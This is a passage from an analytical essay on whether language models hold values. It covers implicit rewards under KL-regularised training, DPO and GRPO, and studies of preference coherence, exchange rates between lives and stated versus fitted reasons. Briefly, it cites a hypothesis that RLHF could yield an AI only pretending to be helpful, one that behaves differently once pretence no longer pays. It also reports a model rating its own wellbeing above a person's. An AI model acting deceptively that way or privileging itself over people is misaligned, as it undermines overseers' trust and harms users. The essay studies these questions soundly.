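$$\sum_x \pi(x)\left[r(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right isn't yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a distribution that we can call π*:

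$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals β log Z − β D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference distribution as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the likelihood, and the trained policy as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues give an example in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy is the distribution we would get by sampling texts from the original model and keeping each with the probability that it is inoffensive. So training has conditioned the model on a text being inoffensive, and a text's inoffensiveness isn't evidence about the world outside the text.

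Suppose a base model has three possible replies to the customer who is owed a refund, and developers train it with β = 1.

| Reply | Reference | Reward | Reference × e<sup>reward</sup> | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the customer off | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Tell half the truth | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Tell the whole truth | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The products add up to 2.15, and dividing each by this total gives the trained policy. The whole truth has the highest reward, but the model tells half the truth slightly more often because it started out three times as likely to do so. Someone who saw only the trained policy might conclude that the developers had rewarded half-truths most.

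### The reward implied by a policy

The formula also works backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward of a reply y to a prompt x:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it can't affect which reply scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by such a term. Once we fix β and a reference policy that gives every reply some probability, any policy that also gives every reply some probability has an implicit reward that is unique up to equivalence.

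This result is what lets direct preference optimisation do without a reward model. A standard assumption about human raters, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Taking the difference removes Z, which is very hard to compute. Training can then adjust the policy directly until its implicit rewards predict the raters' choices. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) uses the same implicit reward in a newer family of training methods.

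In the refund example, comparing the trained policy with the real reference recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. An observer who doesn't know where training started, and assumes that all three replies were equally likely, would infer rewards of 0, 0.31 and 0.21 from the same policy, so the reply that tells half the truth would get the highest reward. Assuming other references gives different rewards. The rewards below are measured from the lowest one in each row.

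| Assumed reference | Implied rewards (put off, half truth, whole truth) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the real one | 0, 1, 2 | Whole truth |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0, 0.31, 0.21 | Half truth |
| (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), the trained policy itself | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| (0.07, 0.27, 0.66) | 2, 1, 0 | Putting the customer off |

For any reward we choose, there is a reference policy that training would have turned into the same trained policy. To find it, we divide the trained policy by the exponential of the reward over β and rescale the result. The value of β is also a free choice, because doubling both β and the rewards leaves the trained policy unchanged.

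Some work seems to recover a reward without any reference model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that every model trained to predict the next token already contains an "endogenous reward". The proof treats the model's raw score for each token as the long-run value of choosing it and derives a reward from these values. *LC-ERD* (2026) relies on the same identity and concludes that pretraining implicitly constructs a reward function.

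The proof assumes that the training text is a nearly optimal demonstration by an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Apart from a constant, this bonus is a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, so the proof uses a reference distribution after all. Suppose the base model that gave the passenger on the night train a 66% chance of ordering tea gave coffee the remaining 34%. This method then assigns tea a reward about 0.66 higher than coffee's. That difference only restates the prediction and gives us no reason to think that the model favours tea.

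### What the choice of reference changes

These results make the division between prior and reward relative, but they don't abolish it, because two people who use the same reference and the same β will get the same rewards from the same policy. A mountain's height also depends on where it is measured from, but it is still a real property of the mountain. Everest is the highest mountain above sea level, while Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller from its base on the ocean floor.

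Anyone who uses a policy to measure what a model favours should therefore state which reference policy they compare it with. This applies equally to deflationists. If they count everything that post-training did as part of the prior, they are using the trained policy as its own reference, and the implied rewards are zero whatever the model does, even if it sacrifices everything to tell the truth.

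The results also leave open what other evidence could show, because each assumes that the observer has only the agent's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair", and an observer could add several kinds of evidence and assumptions.

### Assumptions about competence

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely. For example, if a student revises for weeks and then fails an exam, we assume the student wanted to pass.

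We could rule out the service agent that values deceit and always picks the wrong action by making a modest assumption, such as that an agent usually succeeds at simple tasks it is trying to do. But we still couldn't tell whether the agent values obedience above honesty or values honesty and is weak-willed. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness also depends on an assumption of this kind, that an agent's mistakes are random.

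Our assumptions about people may not suit language models. We know from our own experience roughly which mistakes people make, but a model can fail at something we find easy and succeed at something we find hard. We can still place some trust in an assumption if it leads to correct predictions, but fitting a complete record of choices doesn't favor one assumption over another, because every pair in the service agent's table would fit that record too.

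### More environments

Another proposal is to watch the agent in more situations. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that this works for an agent that always acts optimally. An observer who sees its behaviour in a wide enough range of environments can work out its reward, except for the scale and zero point, which don't affect its preferences. But the service agent's planner is unknown, so it can't be assumed to act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann already give the observer the whole policy, so seeing the agent in new environments can't help the observer choose between the pairs of planner and reward.

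Real researchers, by contrast, have seen only a small part of a model's policy. An agent that is weak-willed about honesty might try to avoid receiving dishonest orders, for instance by asking for a different task. An agent that simply ranks obedience above honesty has no such reason to avoid them. If researchers state both predictions in advance, the experiment can count against one of the hypotheses. Its defenders could always rescue it by adding an exception to the planner, but each exception would make the hypothesis longer and less useful for predicting the next case.

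So testing a model in varied environments can help us choose between specific hypotheses about it, including those in the tests of evidence, means and stakes. But it can't rule out other ways of dividing the same policy into priors and values.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a hand of poker in which Alice has to call or fold. She holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, though he has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and believe, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. The two explanations involve opposite desires and opposite beliefs, but Alice would call under either one.

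If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code would show which version she is, as long as a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A language model's internal states have no such names, so researchers first have to find out what they represent.

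We could also learn about Alice from other hands, such as ones where she can see Bob's cards. If she then calls whenever she is ahead, we would say that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this again relies on normative assumptions, for example that she understands the rules and isn't trying to lose.

### Training history

With language models, we can also use evidence that we never have for people. Developers can save a copy of the model before each stage of training and keep a record of the rewards. In the refund example, a developer with the original copy would know that the reference was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

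Even without that copy, a modest number of the raters' recorded comparisons would be enough to choose between the two references, although both fit the same policy. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, rewards of 1 and 2 mean that raters prefer the whole truth to half of it 73% of the time. Under the rewards implied by the uniform reference, they would prefer it about 48% of the time.

The implied rewards still depend on which training stage is treated as the starting point. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes training as a series of updates in which the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. Suppose the copy with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) came from supervised fine-tuning of a base model with probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Measured from the base model, the final policy implies rewards of 0, 1.98 and 2.98. Fine-tuning accounts for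 0, 0.98 and 0.98 of this, and reinforcement learning for the original 0, 1 and 2. These contributions add up exactly, so a developer can say how much each stage contributed. Whether to call the effect of fine-tuning part of the model's prior depends on the question being asked.

A reference distribution isn't free of values either. Korbak argues that human text contains a lot of information about what people prefer, and that staying close to it may keep a model from acting in ways unthinkable for a person. If the base model sometimes tells the whole truth because many of the writers it learned from cared about honesty, a reward measured relative to that model won't reflect any of their influence.

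There is also a gap between the reward that developers used and whatever the model came to value. In two projects that Korbak and colleagues mention, raters agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on such judgements may not match any one person's values. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness could condition a model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both would score well in training, but they would behave differently when the pretending AI had nothing to gain by keeping it up.

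### Where real training departs from the formula

The exponential formula describes the best policy for one objective, but some popular training methods have a different objective. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, samples several replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policy this process settles on, which differs from the one given by the exponential formula.

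When GRPO compares replies in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal rewards into +1 and −1, which erases the size of the gap between them. Suppose there are only two possible replies and the reference gives the better one a probability of 10%. With β = 1, GRPO settles at about 32%, whether the better reply scored one point more or a hundred. The exponential formula would give 23% for a gap of one and almost 100% for a gap of a hundred. Someone who applied the inverse formula to the GRPO model would wrongly infer a gap of 1.43 in both cases.

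GRPO's penalty started as an estimate of the ordinary KL divergence, but Vojnovic and Yun show that its effect on training is essentially that of the divergence with the two distributions swapped. They find that using the ordinary KL divergence instead, and not dividing by the standard deviation, would restore the exponential formula. The result also depends on the penalty's strength, β. With β = 0.04, the default in one popular software library when they wrote, the probability of the better reply in the example rises from 10% to 96%, so the final policy mostly reflects which reply scored higher and reveals very little about where training began.

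Developers may also leave out the explicit penalty and stop training once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. Hubinger and colleagues don't think the mathematical result covers this case. They cite experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which models trained with an explicit penalty scored higher on the training reward at the same distance, but no higher on the reward it was meant to approximate. They take this as a sign that the two approaches may not differ much in practice. Even with an explicit penalty, a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, or training may stop before reaching it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why, in some experiments, the average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

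Hubinger and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt, about whether a model trained on human feedback is still a conditioned predictor. They call the claim that it is the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Korbak distinguishes this hypothesis from the formula, which describes only the limit that training approaches. The hypothesis could fail if training keeps the machinery a base model uses to predict people with goals, discards the rest of the prediction, and uses that machinery to select the model's own actions. A predictor and an agent of this kind could give the same three replies to the customer with the same probabilities, and the formula would assign them the same implicit reward.

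## How consistent models are when they choose

A predictor and an agent can give the same replies, but neither description helps much if the replies are inconsistent. Suppose a model picks a parrot over a property law, the law over a kayak, and the kayak over the parrot. No ranking fits those choices, so no set of scores for the three outcomes could explain them. Several research groups have measured how consistent models' choices are. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they tested different kinds of consistency.

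### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 chat models released by the end of 2024 to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so a program concentrated on pairs whose scores were still close and on outcomes that had rarely come up. It usually asked each question ten times, at temperature 1.

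They then fitted a random utility model to the answers. This treats the utility of an outcome as a fresh draw from a bell curve each time the model considers it, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here Φ converts z, a distance in standard deviations, into a probability. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the property law has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of ½, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot 84% of the time. The variances account for a model's wavering between close options. But the formula always predicts that the model will choose the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time, so it can't reproduce a cycle. It would fit a model badly if the model's choices contained many cycles, so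 the researchers use the accuracy of the fit as a measure of coherence.

Coherence rose with scale, which was mostly measured by a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable models chose more decisively and more often kept their choice when the order of the options was swapped. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

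Larger models' utilities also came closer to following the expected utility rule from decision theory. Under this rule, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing is the average of the two outcomes' utilities. This held even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average utility of each possible candidate winning, weighted by the model's own probabilities. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

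Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity as it read that outcome alone. In larger models, these predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So a large model's representation of an outcome contains information about where it will rank before any alternative appears. This doesn't show that the model is evaluating the outcome, since the probe could equally be detecting how warmly people write about it.

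Even strong models sometimes answered A regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a learned way of expressing indifference, and they found that averaging the two orders improved the fit. But a slight bias towards the letter A, strong enough to decide only close choices, would produce the same answers at all three amounts. Averaging makes sense under either explanation, but under the second, the answers to close choices reflect a statistical prior favouring the letter A.

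### Exchange rates between lives

The most striking results concern how models trade one group of people against another. For each group X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives with a logarithmic curve:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

An exchange rate compares how many lives from each of two groups have the same utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. The model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

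These rates depend on how sensitive the model is to the number of lives. If two groups' curves have the same slope a, but the constant b is higher for one by g, the exchange rate is e<sup>g/a</sup>. If g is 0.23, the rate is about 1.26 lives to one with a slope of 1, and about ten to one with a slope of 0.1. So a rate of ten to one could reflect a strong preference for one nationality, or a slight preference in a model that barely distinguishes ten lives from a hundred.

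Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed that the ranking of countries also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. They had GPT-4o compare lives from every pair of the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, much as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score. They conclude that such answers are largely responses to the question's format, not signs of stable internal preferences. They note that the experiment isn't an exact replication, because they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates.

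The neutral answers weaken the claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally, but they don't make the forced ranking meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that the model may deny such a preference when asked outright. Post-training could have taught it to treat all lives as equal, while associations from elsewhere in its training decide the outcome when it has to choose. Similarly, a person can sincerely believe that nationality doesn't matter and still show a bias under time pressure. In Watson's terms, the belief would be closer to what this person values, and the bias closer to what sometimes motivates them.

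Unequal numbers would make a better test. An experimenter could ask whether to save ten Americans or one Japanese person, while still allowing a neutral answer. A model that values all lives equally should save the ten, whereas one with a real exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life should be indifferent. If the model answered "No preference" whatever the numbers, it would be declining to compare lives, and its neutral answers would be poor evidence that it values them equally.

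### Changing the answer scale

Khan and colleagues also tested how stable models' answers are, using GPT-4o and four other leading models of the time. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the list of answers or changed whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in a model's answers was often larger than a typical difference between two countries' opinions, measured as the standard deviation of those differences in the human data (0.114).

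The shifts in this benchmark are large enough to ruin a comparison between cultures. They don't show that models are less stable than people, because the benchmark didn't measure how much people's answers shift when the same list is reversed.

The result is also compatible with the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. They found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across seven languages, and when the prompts had typing errors, different option labels or long stretches of unrelated computer code. If every answer moved one step up the scale, the correlation would still be perfect, but the measure used by Khan and colleagues would show a large change. A model can therefore have a stable ranking of outcomes and still give unstable answers about how much it agrees with a statement.

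In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which applicants they preferred. Requiring a rationale before the rating made a large difference when the letters contrasted a long-term with a short-term outlook, but almost none when they differed in deference to hierarchy. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. The researchers assume that these roles shouldn't affect how the letters are judged, which is debatable because an employer and a career coach may have reasons to look for different things.

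Researchers also tested whether a few of a model's attitudes predict the rest. They had the models answer a survey as people from 65 countries would, then grouped the countries by the resulting scores on six cultural dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions agreed with the full grouping little better than chance. Human survey data gave a similar result, so this unpredictability is no reason to deny that models have values.

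### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

A fixed list of outcomes can't show whether a model's preferences extend to cases outside the list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test this in *Incoherent Values?* using the principle that a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They selected outcomes from the earlier study, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property. Each outcome and its versions form a ladder, which might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps in three ways, which left 100 ladders.

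Each step competed against 30 unrelated statements, with 20 trials per pair, half in each order. This produced 3,000 curves for each model, each recording how often the seven steps of one ladder beat one statement. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if it never falls:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

On average, 59.5% of curves passed, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 configurations. These included several models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time, but they didn't always favour the better step more strongly when each was compared with an option from outside the ladder.

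A less demanding test showed a lot of order in the models' choices. The researchers predicted held-out choices from the step number and the identity of the rival statement, and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a trial the ladder step won had a higher predicted chance of winning than one it lost. The average AUC was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers. The shuffled score was still above the 50% expected by chance because some rivals are easier to beat than others whatever the step. The models evidently respond to improvements, though unevenly.

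The strict test is hard to interpret because a flat curve also passes it. A model that picks the rival every time passes, for example, because the win rate is 0 at all seven steps and so never falls. A flat curve provides no evidence that the model cares how good the generator is, though it is sometimes reasonable, since even an excellent generator shouldn't beat a large fall in global poverty. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest monotonicity, but it also had the fewest curves with a statistically significant rise, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as "notably flat".

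| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | On | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | Off | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% |
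| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | Off | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Across all 16 configurations, the two measures correlate at about −0.5. Reasoning raised monotonicity in five of the six models the researchers tested with and without it, and lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. But in all six, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant rise. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models choosing more decisively, which flattens their curves near 0 or 1.

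Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised monotonicity more reliably than size did. Nano, the smallest model, did better with reasoning than the full model did without it, and the middle-sized Mini beat the full model in both conditions. This is evidence against the claim that coherence, at least of this kind, grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues add that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

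The 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model, isn't comparable with the other figures, so it can't show that post-training made the model more coherent. The researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, not by counting its replies. Replies at temperature 0 tend to produce win rates near 0 or 1, so neighbouring steps often tie, and a tie passes the test. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip would make a curve fail. Seven different numbers in random order would pass on average once in 5,040 tries. The supplementary material also describes the base model's trend as running in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with a significant rise in 87.4% of its curves.

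A dip in a curve is also a milder fault than a cycle. In the researchers' example of a failure, the win rate falls from 50% at the fourth step to 48% at the fifth. A cycle would require the model to usually pick the fourth step over the rival, the rival over the fifth step, and the fifth over the fourth. A model could fail the ladder test often and still have very few cycles, so the two studies contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

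Ajayi and colleagues conclude that current models show "inherited distributional regularity" rather than coherent valuation. They note that monotonicity was lowest for religion and personal freedom and highest for life and species, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because those categories contained only one, three and four ladders. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't favour priors over values, because a person who grew up among people who disagreed about religion might well have inconsistent values on the subject too.

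### Fitted weights and stated reasons

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared two kinds of evidence about what a model values, its explanations and the pattern of its choices. Models from four families, each tested with and without reasoning, chose between pairs of options described by four attributes. In one theme, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one that would best improve patients' outcomes over five years. Neither option was ever better on all four attributes.

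From 400 such problems per theme, they estimated how much each attribute mattered to each model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f$$

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d<sub>f</sub> is how many levels better A is than B on attribute f (from −2 to 2), and β<sub>f</sub> is the attribute's weight. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for durability, and β<sub>0</sub> is zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, one level worse on safety, and equal on adherence, the sum is 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.8, and the model chooses A 69% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to the choice, so it counts as the driver.

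On new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices, clearly more than equal weights did. The models also ignored an irrelevant attribute. When the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models named border thickness as the most important attribute in only about 0.2% of cases.

Even so, the attribute that a model named matched the fitted driver only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. The mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the two were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. To test which attribute mattered more, Freedman and Toni removed information from the prompt in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2% of them, compared with 36.0% for the attribute that the model had named.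 The fitted weights were therefore better at identifying what affected the choice, though the stated reasons were also informative.

The choices themselves were only moderately stable. Freedman and Toni collected 12 answers to each problem by varying the order of the attributes, swapping the options and sampling repeatedly. Two answers to the same problem agreed 73.3% of the time, about the rate we would expect if the model chose one option 84% of the time and the other 16%.

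They interpret these results as a weak form of "superficial belief", following Schwitzgebel's view that attitudes are patterns in behaviour. "Belief" may be a better word here than "value", because the prompt supplied the goal, so a high weight on efficacy could just reflect the model's opinion about what helps patients.

### Long answers and questionnaires

Most of these experiments asked for a very short answer. Nair and Wang (2025) compared short answers with long ones in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, using models from five families, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They estimated how strongly each model favoured each of 301 values, such as honesty and privacy, from its choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They then asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, with the most important values first, and scored each value by how early it appeared.

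The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, though somewhat more strongly in post-trained models than in base models. The method may explain some of the mismatch, since choosing an action and ordering a list of arguments are different tasks, and GPT-4o had to identify the values in each argument. Even so, developers should be cautious about using a model's one-letter answers to predict what it will emphasise in an essay.

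*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with a standard psychological questionnaire that measures 19 values with three items each. With a plain prompt, the models gave inconsistent answers to items measuring the same value. The correlations between values also didn't resemble the human pattern, in which people who rate independence highly tend to rate novelty highly too and care less about conformity. An early version of GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, which people rank 16th, and caring for close friends and family 18th, which people rank first.

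One added instruction changed this. When Rozen and colleagues told the models to answer as a person committed to one particular value, such as protecting the natural environment, the correlations came close to the human ones. The models rated related values highly and opposed values low, although the prompt mentioned only one. (The plain prompt was at a disadvantage in this comparison. The human pattern comes from differences between people, and even a perfectly consistent person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times wouldn't reproduce it.)

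Some characters are harder to produce. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers stayed far from those of real people there, even with an optimised prompt. Even when the instruction works, the coherence may belong only to the character the prompt describes.

### Why coherence is not sufficient

A program could choose between outcomes using only a table of how many passages in some corpus describe each one favourably. Given two outcomes, it picks one at random, with probability proportional to its count. If the counts are 300 for the parrot, 100 for the property law and 30 for the kayak, it picks the parrot over the law 75% of the time, the law over the kayak 77% of the time, and the parrot over the kayak 91% of the time.

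These choices contain no systematic cycles and exactly fit a utility function in which each outcome's utility is the logarithm of its count. Rewording the question wouldn't change them as long as the program still recognised the outcomes. A probe could easily find the utilities inside the program. But the choices only reflect training frequencies, and few people would say that the program values parrots.

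Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by saying that utilities "possess far more structure than simple biases". The table has no entry for a 50% chance of a parrot, so it would need an extra rule to evaluate lotteries and another to answer open questions about paintings. The results on lotteries and open questions are therefore better evidence of values than the low rate of cycles. They aren't decisive, because a good predictor could learn to average over outcomes from the large amount of reasoning about gambles in human text.

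One of their experiments shows how easily a model can acquire a ranking from frequencies. They had a large Llama model play six American citizens for each question, with profiles based on census data, and recorded the share of votes for each option. They then trained a smaller Llama model until its probabilities for A and B matched those shares. On new questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. Learning to reproduce vote frequencies had given the small model an orderly set of preferences that still had some influence on its answers to open questions.

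A model with stable values should choose coherently, but so should a model that relies on a fixed set of associations. If both explanations predict equally coherent choices, such choices don't favor either one, even when a utility function fits them perfectly. As with the mouse that always turns right, the values hypothesis has to predict something that the best alternative doesn't.

### Human preference reversals

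Coherence isn't clearly necessary for having values either, since people often lack it. In experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people preferred a bet with a good chance of a small prize to a long shot at a bigger one, but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone picks the safer bet but prices it at $8 and the long shot at $12. They prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $10, and $10 to the safer bet, so their preferences form a cycle.

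People ranked the two bets one way when they compared them directly and the other way when they compared each with a sum of money. The ladder experiment produced a milder version of this pattern in models. They nearly always ranked two steps of a ladder correctly, but sometimes favoured the worse step more when they compared each with an outside statement. If such reversals don't rule out that gamblers want money, they don't by themselves rule out that a model has preferences about the outcomes on a ladder.

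Wording affects people's choices too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 deaths, 22% took it. People don't usually conclude from this that the participants were indifferent to human life.

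Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, and found that GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. On such a curve, a sum loses value quickly over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. Human choices tend to follow the same pattern. Discounting this way would lead a model to reverse some of its choices, preferring the larger, later sum when both are far off but the smaller, earlier one when it is close.

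Suppose a chooser divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1n when it is n months away. Then $1,500 in a year is worth $682 today, so the chooser takes $1,000 now instead. But if both payments are two years further away, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,500 is worth $326, so the chooser plans to wait for the larger sum. Two years later, when the $1,000 is immediately available, the chooser would change their mind and take it. A utility function can perfectly describe the choices on each date, even though the chooser doesn't follow the earlier plan.

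People's inconsistency has limits. If a parent said they would save their child from a fire when the question listed the child first, but a painting when it listed the painting first, we would have good reason to doubt that they valued the child. An interpreter could not attribute values to someone who valued nothing consistently. People can also notice a conflict between their choices and decide which one to give up. To test whether a model can do this, an experimenter could show it two of its own conflicting choices, ask it to resolve the conflict, and check whether the resolution carried over to related choices later in the conversation.

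How much an inconsistency matters therefore depends on which value is in question. An agent that told customers the truth about refunds only when the records listed the refund policy first could hardly be said to value honesty, even if it ranked parrots and kayaks coherently. A model could also reverse itself on religion and personal freedom and still be reliably truthful with customers. None of the 12 categories in the ladder experiment concerned honesty, so its results are little help in judging the customer-service agent.

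## Whether models separate what is likely from what is preferred

Stable values and stable associations can both produce consistent choices. To distinguish them, researchers can compare a model's outputs with its probability estimates. If the outputs followed the estimates alone, a model that put the chance of an event at 50% would describe the event as happening in about half of its outputs. If the proportion differs from the estimate, something besides the estimate must be affecting the outputs. That could be a value or a habit, so the direction of the difference matters, as does whether it serves a goal.

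### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate requests, and it answered 42 in 78% of them. For numbers from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of requests. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

They also stated the odds in the prompt. When the prompt asked for A with 70% probability and B with 30%, the model answered A all 200 times. When they reversed the odds, it switched to B. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model never gave 2, 3 or 4, but it never gave 5 either. It evidently followed whatever part of the instructions a single answer could satisfy.

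Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. For some targets, the log probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14, which makes the first answer over a million times as likely as the second. At a temperature of 2, the highest that the software allowed, a gap of 14 still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1. Getting a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17.

To compare sampling with describing, they used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

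$$TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If the target is a 70/30 split between A and B, a model that always answers A is at a distance of 0.3 from it. Across five tasks, plain sampling had an average distance of 0.52, and none of seven modified prompts brought it below 0.43. When the model instead wrote out the whole distribution in one reply, the distance fell to 0.03.

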